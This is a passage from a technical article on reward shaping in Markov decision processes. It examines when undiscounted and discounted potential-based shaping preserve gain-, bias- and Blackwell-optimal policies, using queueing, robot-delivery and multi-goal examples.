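- for n = 2: 3 − 16 = 4 + ½v(3) − 3, so v(3) = −28.

With two customers present, admitting a third brings in 12 and lowers the relative value by 12, from −16 to −28. Admitting and rejecting are therefore equally good, so the same values v fit both limits. The bias is v minus its average over the states the policy visits. That average is (0 − 6 − 16)/3 ≈ −7.33 under limit 2 and (0 − 6 − 16 − 28)/4 = −12.5 under limit 3. Limit 3 therefore has a higher bias, by 12.5 − 7.33 ≈ 5.17, for any starting number of customers. Schneckenreither solves the nested optimality equations numerically and also finds that both limits have gain 30 and that only limit 3 is bias-optimal.

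Now suppose customers pay the 12 when their service is complete. This is shaping with Φ(n) = −12n. An admission raises n by 1 and adds a shaping reward of −12, which cancels the payment. A completed service lowers n by 1 and adds +12. The average potential is −12 × 1 = −12 under limit 2 and −12 × 1.5 = −18 under limit 3. Limit 3's lead therefore falls by 6, from 5.17 to −0.83, so limit 2 is now bias-optimal.

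| | v(0) | v(1) | v(2) | v(3) | Average, limit 2 | Average, limit 3 | Lead of limit 3 in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on entry | 0 | −6 | −16 | −28 | −7.33 | −12.5 | +5.17 |
| Payment on completion | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4.67 | 5.5 | −0.83 |

The change of 6 is the payment for the extra half customer that limit 3 keeps in the system on average. The gatekeeper has already collected this payment if customers pay on entry, but not if they pay on completion.

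Customers could also pay a deposit *a* on entry and the remaining 12 − *a* on completion. Limit 3's lead is then 5.17 − (12 − *a*)/2. This is zero at *a* = 5/3, so limit 3 is bias-optimal for larger deposits and limit 2 for smaller ones. Each limit has the same gain under all these payment schemes.

### Payment on entry and payment on completion

The reversal also occurs with other numbers. In *Bias Optimality in Controlled Queueing Systems*, Haviv and Puterman (1998) studied the same kind of queue with payment on entry. They showed that at most two control limits can be gain-optimal and that, if there are two, they are consecutive. The larger limit then gives the only bias-optimal stationary policy, which is therefore also Blackwell-optimal. They conjectured that payment on completion would favour the smaller limit, and Lewis and Puterman (2000) confirmed this in *A note on bias optimality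 in controlled queueing systems*.

Haviv and Puterman's proof uses a third optimality equation, nested inside the two that determine gain and bias. But once the limits L and L + 1 are known to be tied and optimal, a shorter calculation gives the direction of both results. Let p be the fraction of time that the queue with limit L + 1 is full. During the rest of the time, it divides its time among 0, 1, …, L customers in the same proportions as the queue with limit L. The average of v under the larger limit is therefore (1 − p) times its average under the smaller limit, plus p times v(L + 1). Subtracting gives

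lead of the larger limit = p × [average of v under limit L − v(L + 1)].

When customers pay on entry, an extra customer has already paid and can only add holding costs and take up room. So v falls as the number of customers rises, v(L + 1) is below the average, and the larger limit leads. In the example, it leads by ¼ × (−7.33 + 28) ≈ 5.17.

With payment on completion, the difference between successive values of v is the net benefit of admitting one more customer. This benefit is positive while admission is worthwhile and zero at L, where the gatekeeper is indifferent. So v rises up to L and is then flat, as in the sequence 0, 6, 8, 8. Now v(L + 1) is above the average, and the smaller limit leads. (If L is 0, the smaller limit admits nobody and the two policies tie in bias as well.)

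A rule for breaking ties can therefore be right for one payment scheme and wrong for another. *Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control* (2024) cites Feinberg and Yang's result for a queue with several classes of customer, each with its own control limit. In their model, the bias-optimal policy is unique and has the largest optimal limit for every class. The paper uses this to show that policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves its actions, ends at the bias-optimal policy if it breaks ties by admitting as many classes as possible. With a single class and payment on completion, the same rule would wrongly choose the larger of two tied limits.

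Moving the payment from arrival to completion counts as shaping only if every admitted customer eventually pays. *Service Rate Control in Queues with Abandonments* (Wu and Ayhan, 2025) compares the two payment schemes in queues where impatient customers may leave without being served. If the price is R, shaping with a potential of −R times the number of customers would add R for every departure, including abandonments. Payment on completion earns nothing from customers who abandon, so the gain is lower by R times the abandonment rate. That rate depends on how fast the manager runs the server, so the change can alter the gain-optimal policy as well as the bias-optimal one.

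If nobody leaves early and the queue has a maximum length, each policy's gain is the same whether payment comes on entry or on completion. Dimitrakopoulos and Burnetas (2018), in *The Value of Service Rate Flexibility in an M/M/1 Queue*, let the manager choose the service speed as well as whom to admit. They find that the optimal policy has the same form under both payment schemes, with a threshold for admission and thresholds for switching speed. The best threshold can still change with the payment date.

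### Whether the initial queue matters

In the admission queue, limit 3's lead is the same from every start because the biases of any two Bellman-optimal policies in a unichain model differ by a constant. To see this, suppose h solves the optimality equation and a policy takes a maximising action in every state. Then the policy satisfies g + h = r + Ph, so its bias is h minus the long-run average of h under that policy. In a unichain model, this average is the same from every starting state. For models where every policy keeps returning to every state, Cao and Zhang (2005), in *Bias Optimality for Multichain Markov Decision Processes*, prove that every gain-optimal policy is also Bellman-optimal and that the biases of any two gain-optimal policies differ by a constant.

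*The Bias Optimal K in the M/M/1/K Queue* (Hautphenne and Haviv, 2015) compares queues with room for K customers under several cost and reward structures, and examines cases where two consecutive values of K tie for the highest gain. Which of the two has the higher bias depends on whether customers pay on arrival or departure. In some cases it also depends on the initial queue length, with one capacity better below a certain length and the other better above it.

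The difference can arise when K is a design choice that affects costs in every state, since the two designs then need not share one optimality equation. For example, if the holding cost is replaced with a rent of 5 per unit time for each place in the system, occupied or not, the rent is 10 for two places and 15 for three. These equal the earlier average holding costs, so both capacities still have gain 30. But the rent is due even when the queue is empty, and the relative values differ between the designs. If customers pay on entry, they are 0, −4, −12 with two places and 0, −3, −9, −18 with three. Subtracting each design's average relative value, −5.33 for two places and −7.5 for three, gives the larger capacity's lead in the first row below.

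| Lead of three places over two | Empty at the start | One customer | Two customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 on entry | +2.17 | +3.17 | +5.17 |
| 6 on entry and 6 on completion | −0.83 | +0.17 | +2.17 |
| All 12 on completion | −3.83 | −2.83 | −0.83 |

Splitting the payment equally is equivalent to shaping with Φ(n) = −6n, which lowers every entry in the first row by 3. A capacity of two then has the higher bias if the queue starts empty, and a capacity of three has the higher bias if one or two customers are already waiting, so neither is better from every starting state. Shaping shifts all the leads by the same amount, but it can reverse some and not others because they were unequal before.

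### When the bias-optimal policies survive

If all gain-optimal policies have the same average potential from each start state, shaping does not change the differences in bias between them, so the bias-optimal policies stay the same. In a unichain model, it is enough to check this condition for the Bellman-optimal policies, because every bias-optimal policy is one of them both before and after shaping. If there is only one Bellman-optimal policy, it remains bias-optimal under any potential.

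The average potentials are equal whenever the tied policies share one stationary distribution, meaning they spend the same long-run fraction of time in each state. This is the case for policies that differ only in their transient states. In Lewis and Puterman's model with a first reward of 100 or 1, both policies end in the absorbing state, so the average potential of each is the potential of that state. Action a keeps its lead of 99 whatever the potential. For example, if Φ is 0 in the start state and a million in the absorbing state, both first rewards rise by a million and still differ by 99.

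Another safe choice is a potential that varies only on the way to the states where the agent will spend its time. Suppose every gain-optimal policy takes a robot to a work area and keeps it there. A potential that rises along the route and is constant inside the work area helps the robot find its way. All the gain-optimal policies have the same average potential, the value inside the area, so shaping doesn't change their order in bias. A potential that also varies between positions inside the work area might speed up learning there, but it can change which of the gain-optimal policies is bias-optimal.

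Sometimes symmetry makes the average potential equal under two policies even though they visit different states. In the two-loop example, any potential with the same value in states 0 and 2 has the same average around both loops. Giving both states a potential of 50 changes the individual rewards a great deal but still leaves loop A ahead by 1.

With many tied policies, the linear test for reward changes also checks whether their average potentials are equal. Treat Φ itself as a reward, keep only the actions that attain the maximum in the optimality equation, and look for a constant c and a second function Ψ such that

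Φ(s) = c + E[Ψ(s′)] − Ψ(s)

for every remaining state-action pair. As before, the test has to leave out states that are transient under every remaining policy. If a solution exists, every Bellman-optimal policy has average potential c. In the swapped loops, the two moves of loop A require c = −1 and those of loop B require c = +1, so no solution exists.

When the original reward is known, a designer does not need the average potentials to be equal. A bias-optimal policy remains bias-optimal as long as no other Bellman-optimal policy has an advantage in average potential larger than its deficit in bias. The averages can differ by no more than the range of Φ over the states that these policies visit in the long run, so a potential is always safe if its range is smaller than the smallest gap between the highest bias and the next. Scaling a potential down far enough will therefore protect the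 bias-optimal policy, but it also weakens the guidance. If several policies are bias-optimal, however, even a tiny potential can break the tie between them.

The choice of potential is more constrained if it must work for many different rewards. Suppose two policies can tie in gain but have different average potentials. Then, for some reward that ties them, the policy with the lower average potential has the higher bias, but by less than the difference in average potential, so shaping reverses their order.

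### Tasks with several terminal states

Episodic tasks have a well-known rule about the potential of terminal states, and it follows from the same formula. Treat each terminal state as an absorbing state with reward 0. If every policy eventually terminates, every gain is 0, and the bias from a state is the expected total reward before termination. The average potential is the expected potential of the terminal state that the agent reaches. Shaping therefore changes the expected total reward from state s by

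expected Φ(terminal state) − Φ(s).

With one terminal state, the first term is the same for every policy, so shaping cannot change how the policies rank. With several terminal states, the model is multichain and the term depends on which one the agent reaches.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. From the initial state, which has potential 0, one action leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the other leads to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 and 100 + 10 = 110, so shaping makes the agent prefer the goal with reward 0. Both choices have gain 0 with or without shaping, so comparing average rewards would not reveal the problem.

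Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Without discounting, any value works if all terminal states share it, because adding a constant to Φ has no effect. With discounting, the shared value generally has to be zero, because its contribution depends on how long the episode lasts. If terminal states have different potentials and the agent can influence which one it reaches, shaping will change the optimal policy for at least one original reward function.

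The rule applies to the potential of the goal states. Setting the last shaping reward to zero instead does not work, as Grześ, who had proposed it in earlier work, explains. Suppose there is an extra state before each goal, these two states have potentials of 1,000 and 10, and the final moves are unshaped. The agent receives a shaping reward of 1,000 or 10 on its first move, and nothing later cancels it, so the totals are again 1,000 and 110. If the goals have potential zero instead, the final moves have shaping rewards of −1,000 and −10, and the totals return to 0 and 100.

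If a simulation stops after a fixed number of steps, the state it stops in also counts as terminal for that run. Its potential should be zero on the last move, but the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. For the admission queue with payment on completion, this means collecting 12 from every customer still in the system when the run stops. The total is then the same as with payment on entry, except for the payments of customers who were present at the start, which do not depend on the limit. A queue that runs for ever has no such final collection, so the difference in outstanding payments remains in the bias.

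### Testing a given potential

For a finite unichain model with known transitions, the check can use any solution h of the optimality equation for the original reward, without first fixing the additive constant in h.

1. In each state, list the actions that attain the maximum. If every state has only one, the bias-optimal policy is unique and survives any shaping.
2. Form the deterministic policies that use only the listed actions. For each one, compute the long-run fraction of time in each state and use these fractions to average h and Φ. Randomised policies need no separate check, because their averages lie between those of deterministic ones.
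3. The policy with the lowest average of h is bias-optimal for the original reward. Its lead over another policy is the other policy's average of h minus its own.
4. For each rival, subtract the bias-optimal policy's average potential from the rival's. The original policy stays ahead if every such difference is smaller than its lead over that rival. Equality produces a tie, and a larger difference reverses the order.

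Suppose the designer of the admission queue wants to discourage long queues by shaping with Φ(n) = −5n, while customers still pay on entry. Only limits 2 and 3 are in the list, and limit 3 leads by 5.17 before shaping. The average potential is −5 for limit 2 and −7.5 for limit 3, so shaping reduces the lead by 2.5, to 2.67, and limit 3 stays bias-optimal. It would lose the lead if the potential fell by more than about 10.33 per customer.

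The first step is sensitive to rounding, because a tiny numerical error can hide a tie or create a false one. Exact fractions avoid this in small models. In larger models, the designer has to decide how small a gap in the optimality equation counts as zero, and should repeat the check with a slightly different tolerance. A learned policy needs more care, because it may not have reached the highest gain. Mahadevan reported an average reward of about 27.5 for this queue in one set of experiments, which Schneckenreither points out is below the optimum of 30.

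The list of policies can also be too long, since two tied actions in each of 20 states give more than a million policies. The method mentioned earlier, maximising the long-run average of −h among the tied policies, avoids listing them. Cao and Zhang justify it for models where every state is recurrent under every policy, and the formula for the bias of a Bellman-optimal policy extends it to unichain models with transient states. After shaping, the quantity to maximise is the average of Φ − h. In the swapped loops, with loop A's bias as h, Φ − h is −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in states 0, 1 and 2. It averages −1 around loop A and 0 around loop B, so loop B is better by 1.

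Policy iteration can solve this second problem. In *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, Cao and Zhang (2005) derive formulas for comparing the biases of two policies with equal gain using quantities computed for only one of them, so the algorithm does not have to evaluate every policy on the list. The designer can run it once with −h and once with Φ − h. If both problems have a unique solution and the solutions match, shaping has not changed the bias-optimal policy.

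If the check fails, a solution found with the shaped reward can still be used to find a policy that is bias-optimal for the original reward. If k solves the shaped optimality equation, then k + Φ solves the original one. Choosing among the tied actions to minimise the long-run average of k + Φ therefore gives a bias-optimal policy. In the swapped loops, this selects loop A again.

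## Shaping with and without a discount factor

Undiscounted shaping can change which policy is bias-optimal because each policy's average potential remains in its bias. Discounting removes this leftover term. Discounted shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), and for a learner that uses the same γ, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards over T steps is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the first term goes to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Discounted shaping therefore changes every policy's value from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), so the differences in value between policies stay the same.

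### What discounted shaping preserves

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that discounted shaping preserves the optimal policies for any transition probabilities. Klassen (2016), in slides of the same title about that paper, adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. For example, a policy whose value is within 0.1 of the best before shaping is still within 0.1 of the best afterwards.

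In the two-loop example, undiscounted shaping made loop B bias-optimal when Φ was −2 in state 0, 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. With discounted shaping and the same potential, the rewards from state 1 are 2 − 2γ and then 2 in loop A, and 2γ and then 0 in loop B. Because Φ is 0 in state 1, the discounted values from that state are still 2/(1 − γ²) for loop A and 2γ/(1 − γ²) for loop B, so loop A still has the higher value.

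Ng and colleagues also proved the converse mentioned earlier, that no other additive change is safe for all transition probabilities. A short argument shows where the potential comes from. Suppose a bonus F has the same discounted total along every infinite path from a given state s, and call that total −Φ(s). Separating the first move from the rest gives −Φ(s) = F(s,a,s′) − γΦ(s′), so

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

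Jenner and colleagues call such a bonus conservative, by analogy with force fields in physics. Any other bonus F adds up to more along some paths than along others from the same start. If two policies therefore collect different total bonuses in some model, adding F to an original reward of −F/2 reverses their order, as in the earlier argument for gains.

Klassen illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 on each move and receives 100 at a goal. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent does better by repeating these two moves forever than by reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping would also subtract 3 for the move back, so the two moves would earn 2 − 4 = −2. The example is based on a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle received a reward for driving towards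 the goal and no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The theorem also covers γ = 1, but only if every policy eventually reaches a single absorbing state where rewards stop. It doesn't cover continuing tasks under the average-reward criterion.

### A larger class for a single known model

A designer who knows the transition probabilities and needs to keep only the optimal policies has much more freedom. Skalse and colleagues describe all the safe rewards for discounted tasks in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as the original if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

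E[R′(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal originally. Ψ is then the optimal value function of the new reward.

To construct a reward with the same optimal actions as the original, the designer can choose any state function Ψ and give each suboptimal action a positive penalty and each optimal action none. The designer then sets the expected reward of each action to Ψ(s) − γE Ψ(s′) minus its penalty. Discounted shaping is the special case where each penalty equals the gap between the action's value and an optimal action's value under the original reward.

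In a model with 10 states, four actions per state and one optimal action in each state, the designer can choose 10 values of Ψ and 30 penalties. The reward also has 40 entries, so any sufficiently small change to it preserves the optimal policy. Discounted shaping has only 10 free numbers.

For average reward, the corresponding condition is E[R′(s,a,s′) + Ψ(s′)] ≤ g′ + Ψ(s) for some constant g′, with equality exactly for the actions that attained the maximum in the original optimality equation. In a unichain model, this condition preserves the Bellman-optimal policies.

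Unlike discounted shaping, reward changes from the larger class can alter the optimal policies if the transition probabilities change. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and earns 1 either way. Replacing the two rewards with 101 and −99 keeps the expected reward at 1, so the optimal policies stay the same. But if the probability of the first state falls to 0.4, the expected reward becomes 0.4 × 101 − 0.6 × 99 = −19. Skalse and colleagues prove that reward changes of this kind can produce any expected reward for the actions whose transition probabilities differ.

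### Why the two kinds of shaping have the same number of free choices

When γ is below 1, different potentials produce different shaping rewards. If two potentials produced the same one, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = γE D(s′) for every action in every state. The largest absolute value of D would then be at most γ times itself, so D would be zero. Discounted shaping therefore has one free parameter per state. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) describes the rewards that shaping can reach from a given reward as a flat surface with one dimension per state.

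In a communicating model, the changes that shift every gain equally also have as many free numbers as there are states, but one of them is the separate constant c. Discounted shaping doesn't need a separate constant because the constant potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ) adds c to every reward.

Baroncini and colleagues use a constant potential to subtract the largest reward from all rewards, so that none is positive. The potential needed to add 1 to every reward is −10 at γ = 0.9, −100 at γ = 0.99 and −1,000 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1, no finite potential works.

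The two classes still match in the limit. Write the discounted potential as −c/(1 − γ) + Ψ(s), with c and Ψ fixed. The expected shaping reward is then

c + γE Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s),

which tends to c + E Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) as γ approaches 1. This is the undiscounted class, with the part of the potential that grew without limit now written as a separate constant.

### When the shaping does not match the learner

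One identity links the two kinds of shaping:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

Undiscounted shaping equals discounted shaping plus (1 − γ) times the potential of the next state. This difference explains the problems that arise when a designer uses undiscounted shaping with a discounted learner, or discounted shaping with an average-reward learner.

| | Learner that discounts by γ | Learner that maximises gain |
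|---|---|---|
| Discounted shaping | Every value changes by −Φ(s₀) | Gain changes by −(1 − γ) × average potential |
| Undiscounted shaping | Value changes by −Φ(s₀) + a weighted average of later potentials | No gain changes |

In a discounted learner with undiscounted shaping, the extra bonus is worth

(1 − γ)[E Φ(s₁) + γE Φ(s₂) + γ²E Φ(s₃) + …].

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ and so on sum to 1, so this is an average of the potentials of the states the agent goes on to visit, with more weight on earlier states. It raises the value of policies that lead to states with high potential. As γ approaches 1, the weighted average tends to the average potential P∗Φ, the same term that changes the bias.

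In the earlier three-state example, the potential (0, 3, 2) left the gains of both loops unchanged. But at γ = 0.9, the undiscounted shaping rewards add about 1.58 to the discounted value of the short loop from state 1 and about 1.77 to that of the long loop. If the short loop's discounted value under the original reward is higher by less than 0.19, shaping makes the long loop the better choice.

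The opposite mismatch, using discounted shaping in an average-reward learner, can change the gain-optimal policy. A common potential is minus the distance to a goal. With this potential and γ = 0.99, an agent whose average distance is 10 earns an extra 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 per step, and an agent that stays further away earns more shaping reward.

Suppose a robot starts each delivery 20 cells from its goal and moves one cell per step. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and returns to the start on the next step. A round takes 21 steps, and the robot's distance from the goal averages 10 over the round. The robot can also wait at the start for no reward.

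| | Delivering | Waiting at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the goal | 10 | 20 |
| Original gain | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 0 |
| Gain with undiscounted shaping | 0.048 | 0 |
| Gain with discounted shaping, γ = 0.99 | 0.148 | 0.2 |

Discounted shaping makes waiting better than delivering unless γ is above about 0.995, because it raises waiting's gain by 10(1 − γ) relative to delivering's. Adding a constant to the potential wouldn't prevent this, because it changes both gains equally. More generally, discounted shaping cannot make a suboptimal policy gain-optimal if (1 − γ) times the range of Φ is smaller than the gap δ between the best gain and the second-best.

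A learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would still choose to deliver, because the extra 0.2 per step for waiting is worth 0.2/0.01 = 20 to it in total, and the shaping rewards for delivering are also worth 20.

The same problem occurs when the shaping reward and the learner use different discount factors. If the shaping uses 0.95 and the learner uses 0.99, each step adds an unintended reward of −0.04 times the next state's potential. The robot would earn an extra 0.8 per step for waiting and about 0.4 per step on average for delivering. A designer who adjusts the learner's discount factor should therefore make the same change in the shaping reward.

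### Removing the need to look ahead

Using undiscounted shaping in a discounted learner can also be a deliberate choice. As shown earlier, shaping with Φ = h, a solution of the average-reward optimality equation, gives maximising actions an expected reward of g and all others less. No policy can then have a discounted value above g/(1 − γ). A policy reaches this value from every state exactly when it is Bellman-optimal for the original reward, so these policies are the optimal ones for the shaped reward at every γ below 1, including γ = 0, where the agent considers only the next reward.

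The printer-and-mail example from Schneckenreither shows how much this can matter. From state 1, a robot can go on a printer round, which takes five steps and pays 5 on the last, or on a mail round, which takes ten steps and pays 20 on the last. (The paper's text gives the mail reward as 10, but its gains of 1 and 2 and its threshold require 20.) The discounted values from state 1 are

- 5γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵) for the printer round;
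- 20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰) for the mail round.

Since 1 − γ¹⁰ = (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), the mail round is worth more when 4γ⁵ > 1 + γ⁵, which simplifies to γ⁵ > 1/3. The exact threshold, given earlier as about 0.80, is therefore 3^(−1/5) ≈ 0.803. Mahadevan gave 0.75, which Schneckenreither corrected.

Below this threshold, discounted shaping with the matching γ can't make the robot choose the mail round, because it preserves the discounted-optimal policy, but undiscounted shaping can. For example, if Φ is 0 in state 1 and rises by 2 with each step of the mail round, it reaches 18 before the last move. Each of the first nine moves then gives a shaped reward of 2, and the last gives 20 − 18 = 2.

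These potentials solve the optimality equation with g = 2. On the printer round, the equation gives −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the four states after state 1.

| | Original rewards | Rewards after shaping with Φ = h |
|---|---|---|
| Printer round | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | −3, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Mail round | 0 nine times, then 20 | 2 ten times |

Only the first step of the printer round has a reward below 2. It falls short by 5, which is what the robot loses by making one printer round, since it collects 5 in the time it could have collected 10. The table below gives the discounted values from state 1.

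| γ | Printer, original | Mail, original | Printer, shaped | Mail, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.04 | −1.16 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.05 | 3.01 | 2.56 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 8.01 | 11.90 | 7.79 | 20 |

The potential doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the designer uses half of it on the mail round and none on the printer round. The first nine mail moves then give a reward of 1 each, and the last gives 11. Even a reward of 1 on every step is worth more than a reward of 5 at the end of every five steps, so the robot chooses the mail round at every γ. But a tenth of the potential isn't always enough. At γ = 0.65, it makes the mail round worth 0.95, while the printer round is worth 1.01.

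A general bound relates the error in the potential to how much the agent can discount. Let k = h − Φ, and let w be the difference between the largest and smallest values of k. Any policy optimal for the shaped reward at discount factor γ has gain at least g − (1 − γ)w in the original task.

- Since k solves the shaped optimality equation, a Bellman-optimal policy has an expected shaped reward of g + k(s) − E k(s′). Its discounted value is g/(1 − γ) + k(s) minus a weighted average of later values of k, which is at least g/(1 − γ) − w.
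- The policy that is optimal at γ has at least this value in every state. Averaging V = r + γPV over the states it visits in the long run shows that its average value is its gain divided by 1 − γ.
- Its gain divided by 1 − γ is therefore at least g/(1 − γ) − w. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives the bound.

Without shaping, h ranges from −3 to 18 in the printer-and-mail example, so w = 21. The two gains differ by 1, so the bound guarantees the mail round only for γ above about 0.952, whereas the true threshold is 0.803. If the potential is accurate enough to make w less than 1, the bound guarantees the mail round at every γ.

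Some practical evidence supports this for discounted tasks, where the ideal potential is the optimal value function. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes a study in which researchers trained a controller directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero. Its main case study, a cart-pole, used a value function computed in simulation, which is equivalent to using that function as the potential. When the value function was too inaccurate, the researchers had to raise the discount factor.

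A simple estimate of each state's value may be enough to speed up learning. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid tasks, each step had a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They assumed that the agent makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step, so they estimated a state's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. They tried both this estimate and half of it as the potential, and reported that potentials based on distance can greatly reduce learning time.

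### Normal forms and reward balancing

Suppose the designer shapes with Φ = h and then subtracts g from every reward. In each state, the best actions now have an expected reward of 0 and all others have a negative expected reward, so the agent can act optimally by always choosing an action whose expected reward is 0. Recent work on discounted tasks calls this kind of reward a normal form and bases algorithms on it.

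Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach, called reward balancing, in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*. Reward balancing repeatedly changes the reward by discounted shaping until the reward is close to normal form, whereas most algorithms keep the reward fixed and improve their estimates of state values. In the worst case, it takes about as many iterations as value iteration, the standard method of repeatedly applying the optimality equation to estimates of state values. When the model has a hierarchical structure, it finishes in finitely many steps.

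Baroncini and colleagues proved that discounted shaping can turn each reward into exactly one normal form. They showed that a reward is in normal form exactly when the highest reward available in each state is 0. For example, in a problem with a single state and two actions, rewards of 1 and 2 become −1 and 0 in normal form.

In the printer-and-mail example, the normal form depends on the discount factor γ. Only state 1 offers a choice, so at most one move has a negative reward.

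| Criterion | Move with a negative reward | Its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | First step of the mail round | −0.035 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | First step of the printer round | −1.59 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | First step of the printer round | −4.56 |
| Average reward | First step of the printer round | −5 |

The penalty moves from one round to the other at the threshold of 0.803, then approaches the average-reward figure as γ approaches 1.

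In *Revisiting Value Iteration*, Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) extend the normal form to average reward for models whose optimal policy has a single recurrent class. They use it to study how quickly value iteration converges, which matters to a designer who wants to compute h to use as a potential. If the optimal policy is also unique and aperiodic, errors in the differences between state values shrink geometrically even without discounting. The mail round is periodic, but giving the agent a small chance of staying put at each step removes the periodicity and, as they note, leaves the gains unchanged.

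An average-reward task can have more than one normal form. In a unichain model the normal form is unique, because the solutions h differ only by a constant. In the two-room model, where staying has a reward of 0 and crossing has a reward of −1, the original reward is already in normal form. Shaping with a potential of 0 in the first room and 1 in the second raises the reward for crossing to the second room to 0 and lowers the reward for crossing back to −2. The shaped reward is also in normal form, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid crossing to the second room, which has a reward of −1 in the original task.

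## Which reward changes keep Blackwell-optimal policies

Discounted shaping is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies only if it uses the learner's own discount factor. No single shaping factor can do this under Blackwell optimality, because a Blackwell-optimal policy must be optimal at every γ close enough to 1 under one fixed reward. In the delivery robot example, fixing the shaping factor at 0.99 gave waiting a higher average reward than delivering, so waiting became Blackwell-optimal.

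Multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant c to every reward keeps the same Blackwell-optimal policies. The first change multiplies every discounted value by that number, and the second adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's value, so neither changes the ranking of policies at any γ.

Undiscounted shaping is also a fixed reward, but as shown earlier, it adds a discounted average of later potentials to each policy's value, and this average usually depends on the policy. Let U_γ(s) be the discounted value that a policy would have from state s if Φ were the reward. In these terms, shaping adds

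[(1 − γ)U_γ(s) − Φ(s)]/γ

to the policy's value. In the two-loop example, potentials of −1, 0 and 1 in states 0, 1 and 2 make every move earn 1, so both loops become Blackwell-optimal. Doubling the potentials leaves only loop B.

### One more condition at each order

Expanding the discounted value near γ = 1 shows how shaping affects each criterion. Write x for (1 − γ)/γ, which tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, use an expansion equivalent to

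γV_γ(s) = g/x + h(s) + x y₁(s) + x² y₂(s) + …

As before, y₁ is the bias for the reward −h, y₂ is the bias for the reward −y₁, and so on. The extra factor γ on the left doesn't affect comparisons between policies. For γ near 1, the first coefficient in which two policies differ determines which has the higher value.

Shaping changes γV_γ(s) by x × γU_γ(s) − Φ(s). The expansion of γU_γ(s) has the same form as that of γV_γ(s), with Φ as the reward, and multiplying it by x moves each coefficient to the next higher power of x.

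| Coefficient of the original value | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| Gain g | Nothing |
| Bias h(s) | Average potential − Φ(s) |
| y₁(s) | The bias of Φ, treated as a reward |
| y₂(s) | The y₁ of Φ, treated as a reward |

Any potential therefore preserves all comparisons of gain. To preserve every difference in bias, Φ must have the same long-run average under all the policies compared, from each starting state. Preserving the differences in y₁ also requires Φ to have the same bias under all of them, and each later coefficient adds another condition.

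The earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 on the next step shows that a potential can meet the condition for bias but not the one for y₁. Suppose the two choices lead through different intermediate states to the same absorbing state. The designer gives the intermediate state on the waiting route a potential of 2 and every other state 0. Both average potentials are 0, so the biases still tie. After shaping, waiting earns 2 and then −1, which is worth 2 − γ, while taking the reward at once is still worth 1. Waiting is therefore better at every γ below 1, so shaping has reversed the Blackwell-optimal choice. With a potential of 1, both choices earn 1 and then 0, so they tie at every γ.

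Differences can appear much later in the expansion. Suppose two four-move routes lead from a start state to the same absorbing state, and neither route has any original reward. The start and absorbing states both have potential 0.

| | Potentials along the way | Shaping rewards | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, −2, 0 | 2γ − 2γ² |
| Route 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ |

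After shaping, Route 2's discounted value is higher by (1 − γ)³, which is one millionth at γ = 0.99. The routes still tie in gain, bias, y₁ and y₂. Both were Blackwell-optimal before shaping, but only Route 2 is afterwards.

The list of conditions is finite because comparisons up to order n, the number of states, determine the Blackwell-optimal policies. For deterministic models whose rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, Allamigeon and colleagues prove that a smaller order, proportional to √(n(1 + log W)), is enough.

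### Changes that are safe for every original reward

A fixed addition d(s,a) preserves the Blackwell-optimal policies for every original reward only if all policies have the same discounted value under d when γ is near 1. Otherwise, adding d to an original reward of −d/2 would turn the best policies into the worst.

Grand-Clément and Petrik show in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that a policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. So if two such values agree for all γ near 1, they agree at every γ below 1. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, so the added reward d(s,a) must be the same for every action in state s. Comparing the coefficients of each power of γ then shows that the expected addition at any later step cannot depend on what the agent does.

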